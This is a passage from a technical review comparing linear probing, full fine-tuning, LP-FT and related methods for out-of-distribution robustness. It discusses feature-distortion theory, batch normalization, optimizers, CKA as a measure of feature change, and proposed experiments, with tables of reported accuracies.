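| FT | 81.2 | 69.5 | 88.3 |
| FT with conversion | 84.1 | 81.5 | 89.0 |
| LP-FT | 90.8 | 87.0 | 91.4 |
| LP-FT with conversion | 91.7 | 85.5 | 89.4 |
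| DAFT without conversion | 90.5 | 73.1 | 89.5 |
| DAFT | 92.4 | 87.5 | 90.0 |

Conversion alone closes about two thirds of the gap between FT and LP-FT with CLIP, and between a fifth and a third of it with the other two backbones. So a sizable share of the apparent benefit of probing can come from batch normalization. Even with the conversion, FT trails LP-FT by 2.4 to 6.7 points, and LP-FT's lower learning rate could explain some of that difference.

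The CLIP column is the best evidence for distortion that the head does not control. DAFT's treatment of the head gets only 73.1% without conversion, and conversion adds 14 points. Conversion does not reliably help LP-FT, perhaps because frozen statistics already prevent the sudden change in features.

Across six OOD tests, Ha and colleagues' results give these averages:

| Backbone | LP | FT | LP-FT | DAFT |
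|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo | 69.0 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 75.7 |
| CLIP | 69.9 | 61.6 | 73.0 | 74.3 |
| SwAV | 68.0 | 72.9 | 71.9 | 74.5 |

(For the satellite images in FMoW, the MoCo row uses a version pretrained on such images.)

DAFT beat LP-FT on 17 of the 18 OOD comparisons and had the best ID accuracy on every dataset. It also had an extra learning rate to tune, which may explain some of its lead. On FMoW, it changed the pretrained features less than LP-FT did, which fits the feature-distortion account even though DAFT has no probing stage.

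LP-FT's advantage over FT varies widely here. It beat FT by 11 points with CLIP and by three with MoCo, but lost by one with SwAV. Most of that loss came from FMoW, where LP-FT trailed FT by eight points on both ID and OOD data. Ha and colleagues argue that LP-FT's small learning rate leaves the head almost as probing left it, which hurts when the new images are very different from the pretraining ones. On Cityscapes, where a network labels every pixel of a street scene, LP-FT scored 66.4 on a measure of overlap with the correct regions, only 0.7 points above LP and well below FT's 74.4.

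### The choice of optimizer

The optimizer can change OOD accuracy by as much as probing does. In *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD*, Kumar, Shen and colleagues (2022) compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses one learning rate for every weight, with AdamW, which takes relatively smaller steps for weights with consistently large gradients. They fine-tuned seven networks with randomly initialized heads on five datasets, trying six learning rates for each optimizer.

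Average OOD accuracy was 72.0% with SGD and 76.0% with AdamW. AdamW's advantage was 8.1 points for a CLIP vision transformer, but the two optimizers were about equal for an older kind of ResNet.

The problem was in the first layer. In the newer networks, its gradients were much larger than those of the other layers, so SGD either changed it too much or changed the rest too little. Freezing that layer, which usually holds less than 1% of the weights, raised SGD's average to 76.7% but hardly helped AdamW, which reached 76.5%.

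Kumar, Shen and colleagues also pretrained the same ResNet with each optimizer, and found that fine-tuning with SGD worked well after SGD pretraining but lost OOD accuracy after AdamW pretraining. This might help explain why FT does so badly with CLIP's ResNet-50, since OpenAI pretrained CLIP with a form of Adam, whereas Ha and colleagues fine-tuned it with SGD. Nobody in these studies tested this directly. If this explanation is right, LP-FT's smaller updates may partly compensate for a poor choice of optimizer, and FT with AdamW, or with the first layer frozen, would be a fairer baseline.

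### What a matched comparison would hold fixed

A matched experiment would vary only the starting head. Both methods would use the same optimizer, batch size, augmentation, normalization mode and number of backbone training epochs. Both would also try the same learning rates, over a range wide enough that neither method's best rate is at the edge. Reporting the results at every rate would show whether the head matters when the step size is fixed, and reporting them at each method's best rate would show whether probing is useful in practice.

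Checking the role of batch normalization also requires testing both heads with frozen statistics and with converted layers. Running FT with frozen statistics would be especially informative because LP-FT normally uses that setting.

How carefully FT is tuned also affects the gain. Three groups trained a CLIP ResNet-50 on DomainNet sketches. FT's OOD accuracy was 55.5% for Kumar and colleagues, 45.2% for Trivedi and colleagues and 53.9% for Ha and colleagues, while LP-FT's stayed between 79.9% and 82.5%. The size of LP-FT's advantage therefore depends partly on the FT run used as the baseline, but ordinary variation in tuning can't explain a difference of at least 25 points. DAFT scored 82.6% on the same test without a probing stage, so the gain doesn't require probing first.

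## Tests that separate the explanations

A matched comparison of LP-FT and FT would show whether the starting head matters, but not why. To learn why, researchers need experiments for which the explanations predict different results. The table gives their predictions for six manipulations. Each cell lists feature change, then OOD accuracy, both relative to ordinary LP-FT, with two exceptions. The penalty row compares FT with and without the penalty, and the accuracy entry in the last row is LP-FT's lead over FT. "Depends" means the result depends on how much the pretrained features needed to change.

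| Manipulation | Feature distortion | Initial error | Head norm | Simplicity bias | Measured so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the probed head | unclear / unclear | less / depends | less / higher | unclear / same | less / untested |
| Stop the probe early | more / lower | more / depends | more / lower | unclear / unclear | more / ID only |
| Smooth the probe's labels | more / lower | more / depends | more / lower | unclear / unclear | more / ID only |
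| Penalize feature change | less / higher | less / depends | less / higher | less / unclear | untested / higher |
| Make the probe use harder features | same / same | more / depends | unclear / unclear | unclear / higher | same / higher on some tasks |
| Weaken the pretrained features | more / smaller lead | more / smaller lead | more / smaller lead | unclear / smaller lead | untested / LP falls behind FT |

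Calibration has no column because calibration error does not appear in the update equation, so it predicts no difference in either outcome.

The accounts share many predictions. Three of them predict more feature change when the probe stops early or trains on smoothed labels. Ren and colleagues observed this, but the result does not favor any of the three over the others. All four predict a smaller lead for LP-FT when the pretrained features are weak. Enlarging the head or making the probe use harder features distinguishes the accounts better. Tomihari and Sato found that larger heads reduced feature change, but they did not report accuracy for those runs. Trivedi and colleagues' modified probes raised OOD accuracy on the dominoes and CIFAR-10 but made little difference on Living-17 and DomainNet. Only the simplicity-bias account clearly predicts the gains.

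The head-norm account explains only how far the features move. Its predictions about accuracy depend on the assumption that less movement is better, which is the main point in dispute.

### Whether less feature change causes the gain

Most of the evidence that feature change lowers OOD accuracy comes from comparing whole methods. FT changes the features more than LP-FT and is usually less accurate OOD, but it also starts with more error and a smaller head, and it often trains at a higher learning rate. Any of these could lower accuracy directly and change the features as a side effect. An intervention would change only how far the features move. This is hard because feature change is an outcome of training, so experimenters can only influence it indirectly, for example with a penalty or a lower learning rate for the backbone, and these have other effects too.

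Even in the linear model of Kumar and colleagues, the amount of feature change does not determine the error on the unseen axis. In the two-input example, fine-tuning from a starting head of 0 or 2 moves the backbone's training-axis entry by almost the same distance (0.30 and 0.29), but the error on the unseen axis is 0.27 with the first head and 0.75 with the second.

### Other ways to protect the features

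The nearest thing to an intervention on images is a comparison that Kumar and colleagues ran on Living-17. They tried three ways of protecting the features without probing first. One used a learning rate ten times higher for the head than for the backbone. Another penalized the distance between the backbone's weights and their pretrained values. The third, side-tuning, freezes the pretrained network and trains a second, randomly initialized ResNet-50 beside it, and the head reads the sum of the two networks' features. Accuracies in percent:

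| Method | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| FT | 97.1 | 77.7 |
| FT with a weight penalty | 97.1 | 80.0 |
| FT with a tenfold head learning rate | 97.2 | 80.4 |
| Side-tuning | 95.5 | 81.0 |
| LP | 96.5 | 82.2 |
| LP-FT | 97.8 | 82.6 |

All three raised OOD accuracy by 2.3 to 3.3 points, closing about half to two thirds of the gap between FT and LP-FT. None raised ID accuracy by more than 0.1 points, so a better fit to the task cannot explain the gain. This is good evidence that protecting the pretrained features helps on Living-17, whether or not the protection comes from a probe.

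The linear theory also predicts a partial improvement from the faster head. If the head's learning rate is $c$ times the backbone's, the quantity that stays constant during training becomes $v^2/c - b^2$. In the two-input example with $c = 10$ and a starting head of 0, the head ends at 0.90, instead of 0.67 under ordinary FT, and the backbone's training-axis entry moves by 0.06 instead of 0.30. The model then predicts 0.72 on the unseen axis, where ordinary FT predicts 0.53 and the true value is 0.80.

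The same model makes a stronger prediction for the weight penalty. If the features are perfect, even a weak penalty eventually removes all the OOD error, because the correct solution is the only one with no training error and no penalty. On Living-17, the penalty removed only about half the gap. The training may have been too short for a weak penalty to work, or the features may have needed to change somewhat. Kumar and colleagues may also have chosen too weak a penalty, because they picked among five strengths by ID validation accuracy, which gives no reason to prefer a strong one. LP, which amounts to an infinitely strong penalty, scored 82.2% OOD.

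The comparison cannot show how OOD accuracy varies with the amount of feature change, because it includes no feature distances for the three alternatives. Side-tuning may not reduce the change by much. It leaves the pretrained network intact, but the features that reach the head still change by whatever the second network adds. Besides protecting the backbone, the tenfold learning rate lets the head grow faster and removes training error sooner, so the head-norm and initial-error accounts predict the same improvement. Ren and colleagues explain the practice in similar terms, saying that a head that learns quickly settles on a consistent direction early and leaves the backbone less error to correct.

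LP and LP-FT are within each other's error bars OOD, so Living-17 also cannot show whether a little feature change is better than none.

In federated learning, similar protections worked less well. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned shared models on individual clients' data with lower learning rates, with a penalty on distance from the shared weights, or with most weight updates masked. Across the settings they tried, accuracy on other clients' data kept falling as local training went on. Limiting how far the weights moved may have slowed this decline, but it did not stop it.

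### The same amount of change with opposite results

Trivedi and colleagues measured feature change with CKA, a similarity score that equals 1 when fine-tuning leaves the features unchanged. Accuracies are in percent:

| Dataset and method | CKA | ID | OOD | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LP | 1.00 | 91.4 | 81.9 | 69.1 |
| CIFAR-10, FT | 0.68 | 95.4 | 87.5 | 74.3 |
| CIFAR-10, LP-FT | 0.79 | 94.4 | 86.8 | 69.2 |
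| DomainNet, LP | 1.00 | 89.1 | 80.1 | 60.2 |
| DomainNet, FT | 0.61 | 76.1 | 45.2 | 51.9 |
| DomainNet, LP-FT | 0.92 | 89.9 | 79.9 | 63.4 |
| Living-17, LP | 1.00 | 95.2 | 81.2 | 70.1 |
| Living-17, FT | 0.78 | 95.2 | 71.7 | 70.1 |
| Living-17, LP-FT | 0.99 | 96.4 | 82.6 | 74.3 |

The method that changed the features most did worst OOD on DomainNet and Living-17 but best on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, FT also beat LP-FT on a second set of corruptions (75.5% to 67.9%), on images altered to fool the network (2.3% to 0.2%), and at detecting images unlike any in the task. LP-FT was ahead only on one of the two OOD tests, by 0.4 points.

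FT on Living-17 and LP-FT on CIFAR-10 started from the same MoCo backbone and have almost exactly the same CKA, 0.785. On OOD data, FT scored 9.6 points below LP on Living-17, while LP-FT scored 4.9 points above LP on CIFAR-10. A rule that less change is always better cannot explain both results, so the effect of a given amount of change must depend on the task, the kind of change, or both.

Trivedi and colleagues favor the task as the explanation. Living-17 is a subset of ImageNet, on which the backbone was pretrained, so its features already suited the unfamiliar bears. They say CIFAR-10 requires more change to the features. This is plausible, but they infer how much change a task requires partly from how well FT did on it, so the requirement can't be used to predict the result for a new task. Ren and colleagues face the same difficulty. They call the choice of how much change to allow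 heuristic, and recommend trying several probing lengths and comparing validation accuracy. That works for ID accuracy, but the probing length that does best on ID validation data may allow the wrong amount of change for shifted data.

The DomainNet collapse is limited evidence about robustness because FT generalized badly to new sketches as well as to photographs and paintings. Its ID accuracy was 14 points below LP-FT's, even though it reached high accuracy on its training images. Trivedi and colleagues suspect that the network learned shortcuts. The learning rates for the two methods also differed a thousandfold, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of feature change.

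### Probing before LoRA

Language models supply a clearer counterexample. On the sentiment task, Tomihari and Sato also tested LoRA with and without a probing stage. The table averages feature change and OOD accuracy over the three OOD sets:

| Method | Head norm | Feature change | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP | 120 | 0 | 83.0 | 49.8 |
| FT | 0.95 | 17.7 | 88.7 | 56.4 |
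| LP-FT | 120 | 2.2 | 88.9 | 57.1 |
| LoRA | 1.8 | 7.7 | 86.1 | 58.3 |
| LoRA after probing | 118 | 2.2 | 88.2 | 54.8 |

Probing first cut feature change about eightfold for full fine-tuning, and OOD accuracy rose by less than a point. For LoRA, it cut feature change by a factor of 3.5, while ID accuracy rose by two points and OOD accuracy fell by about 3.5 points. The OOD drop was 3.3 points on Dynasent, 6.5 on SemEval and 0.6 on SST-5, and the first two drops are about twice the variation between random seeds. This trade of OOD accuracy for ID accuracy is the opposite of what probing first did in the image experiments.

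One reason may be that the probe scored only 49.8% on these OOD sets. A large head and nearly fixed features keep the final predictions close to the probe's, which here preserved many wrong answers. But this cannot fully explain the results, because LP-FT was about two points more accurate OOD than LoRA after probing, even though both ended with the same average feature change and almost the same head norm. The two methods change different weights, so they may have moved the features in different directions. Tomihari and Sato also tuned each method's learning rate separately, which could have contributed to the difference.

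### Weaker pretrained features

Under the feature-distortion account, LP should beat FT on OOD data only if the pretrained features are good enough. Kumar and colleagues tested this condition on Living-17 by replacing their usual MoCo-v2 backbone with the older, weaker MoCo-v1. OOD accuracy fell by 16 points for LP but only 7 for FT, which put FT ahead by 71% to 66%. This shows that leaving the pretrained features unchanged helps only when they are good enough. The test is closer to an intervention than the comparisons across datasets, because the task and the test images stayed the same.

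However, factors other than feature distortion could also explain the reversal. A weak probe leaves more error to correct, may have a smaller head, and has fewer of the harder features to draw on. LP-FT's accuracy with the MoCo-v1 backbone would be more useful, but Kumar and colleagues do not report it. If LP-FT still beat FT, the probe would have to help in some way other than by preserving good features.

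*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) also finds no general advantage in leaving the features unchanged, in a broader comparison of seven ways of adapting a network across six training domains. LP had the lowest OOD accuracy, at 61%, and FT had the highest, at 73%. The methods other than LP differed little. In these tasks, changing the features helped, but how the training changed them mattered much less.

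### What distance and CKA measure

All these comparisons depend on a measure of feature change, and none of the usual measures matches the uneven change the theory describes.

Average Euclidean distance doesn't capture the direction in which features move, and it depends on their scale. Under FT, the average distance was 2.08 on DomainNet and 0.019 on Living-17, but the DomainNet network came from CLIP and the Living-17 network from MoCo, so the hundredfold difference is weak evidence of which was more distorted.

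Comparing the distances for ID and OOD inputs comes closer to the theory. Kumar and colleagues made this comparison for both FT and LP-FT on five datasets, and ID features moved more in nine of the ten cases. The exception was FT on FMoW, where the features of African and European images moved 15% more than those of North American ones. On Living-17, OOD features moved 11% less than ID features. LP-FT led FT by 4.8 points OOD on both datasets, so the direction of the unevenness made no visible difference to the gain. (The FMoW lead is less secure, since it disappeared when FT's settings were chosen on OOD data.)

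Trivedi and colleagues consider CKA better suited to measuring distortion than Euclidean distance. In its simplest form, for matrices $Z_0$ and $Z_1$ that hold the old and new features of the same images with the average subtracted,

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\|Z_1^\top Z_0\|_F^2}{\|Z_0^\top Z_0\|_F\,\|Z_1^\top Z_1\|_F}$$

Rotating all the features together or multiplying them by one number leaves CKA at 1. This is useful because a new head can undo either change, but it also means that CKA can miss the distortion the theory describes. In the two-input example, FT multiplies the feature of every training input by 1.5 and leaves the unseen axis unchanged. Trivedi and colleagues report CKA on ID data, which would be exactly 1 in this example even though the output on the unseen axis is a third too low. With equal numbers of inputs from the two axes, CKA is still 0.96, above the 0.9 that they treat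 as a sign of minimal distortion.

CKA is also insensitive to features that vary little. In the earlier example of simplicity bias, the easy feature is five times as large as the hard one. If fine-tuning replaced the hard feature with random noise of the same size, CKA would still be about 0.999. This weakens the argument for the simplicity-bias account that relies on the modified probes improving accuracy on CIFAR-10 without changing CKA much. Those probes could still have preserved harder features that the ordinary probe lost.

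Different measures can disagree about which of two networks changed more. In Ren and colleagues' label-smoothing experiment with a SimCLR backbone, smoothing the labels only for fine-tuning gave a larger squared Euclidean distance than smoothing them only for probing (3.04 against 1.84), but a smaller cosine distance, which measures only change in direction (0.011 against 0.014). The network with smoothing only for fine-tuning was less accurate, so higher accuracy went with a smaller Euclidean distance but a larger cosine distance.

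A measure closer to the theory would be the error of a single linear map that is fitted from the old features to the new ones on ID images, then used to predict the new features of OOD images. A rotation or rescaling shared by all images would not increase this error. In the two-input example, the map multiplies by 1.5, so it predicts a feature of 1.2 on the unseen axis, where the actual feature is 0.8. If feature distortion causes the loss of OOD accuracy, the error should be larger in networks that lose more accuracy, even among networks with the same average distance or CKA.

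### Separating head size, head direction and initial error

The starting head has a size, a direction and an initial error, and changing one usually changes another. Enlarging a probed head, for example, also changes the residuals. An experimenter could cancel that effect by storing the larger head $cV$ and dividing its output by $c$:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{c}\,(cV)\,\phi(x) + b$$

The predictions, the residuals and the push on the features, $V^\top\delta$, are then the same as before. The only difference is that the head learns $c^2$ times more slowly, because the gradient on the stored weights is $1/c$ as large and each change to those weights has $1/c$ the effect on the scores. Under plain gradient descent, making the head ten times larger without changing the predictions is therefore equivalent to keeping the original head and making its learning rate a hundred times lower.

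The size of the stored weights therefore matters only through how strongly the scores respond to the features and how fast the head learns compared with the backbone. Researchers can vary these two factors independently by rescaling the head without the compensating division and by changing the head's learning rate. The Living-17 experiment raised the head's learning rate tenfold, but it started from a random head, not a probed one.

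Separating the effect of the head's direction from that of its size requires at least two starting heads: a random head scaled up to the size of a probed one, and a probed head scaled down to the size of a random one. The enlarged random head has the wrong direction and a large initial error, so only the head-norm account predicts that it will protect the features. The shrunken probed head has the right direction, but its predictions are nearly uniform, so the initial-error and head-norm accounts both predict that the features will change more and that much of the protection will be lost. If this head still kept most of LP-FT's OOD advantage, its direction would be the more likely cause, as the simplicity-bias account suggests.

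Tomihari and Sato's rescaling experiment came close to this design. On the sentiment task, multiplying the random head by 100 brought its norm to about 95, near the probed head's 120. The smallest factor they used reduced the probed head's norm only to about 12, more than ten times the random head's. In these runs, they recorded how far the features moved on the three OOD sets, which already have the labels needed to measure OOD accuracy as well.
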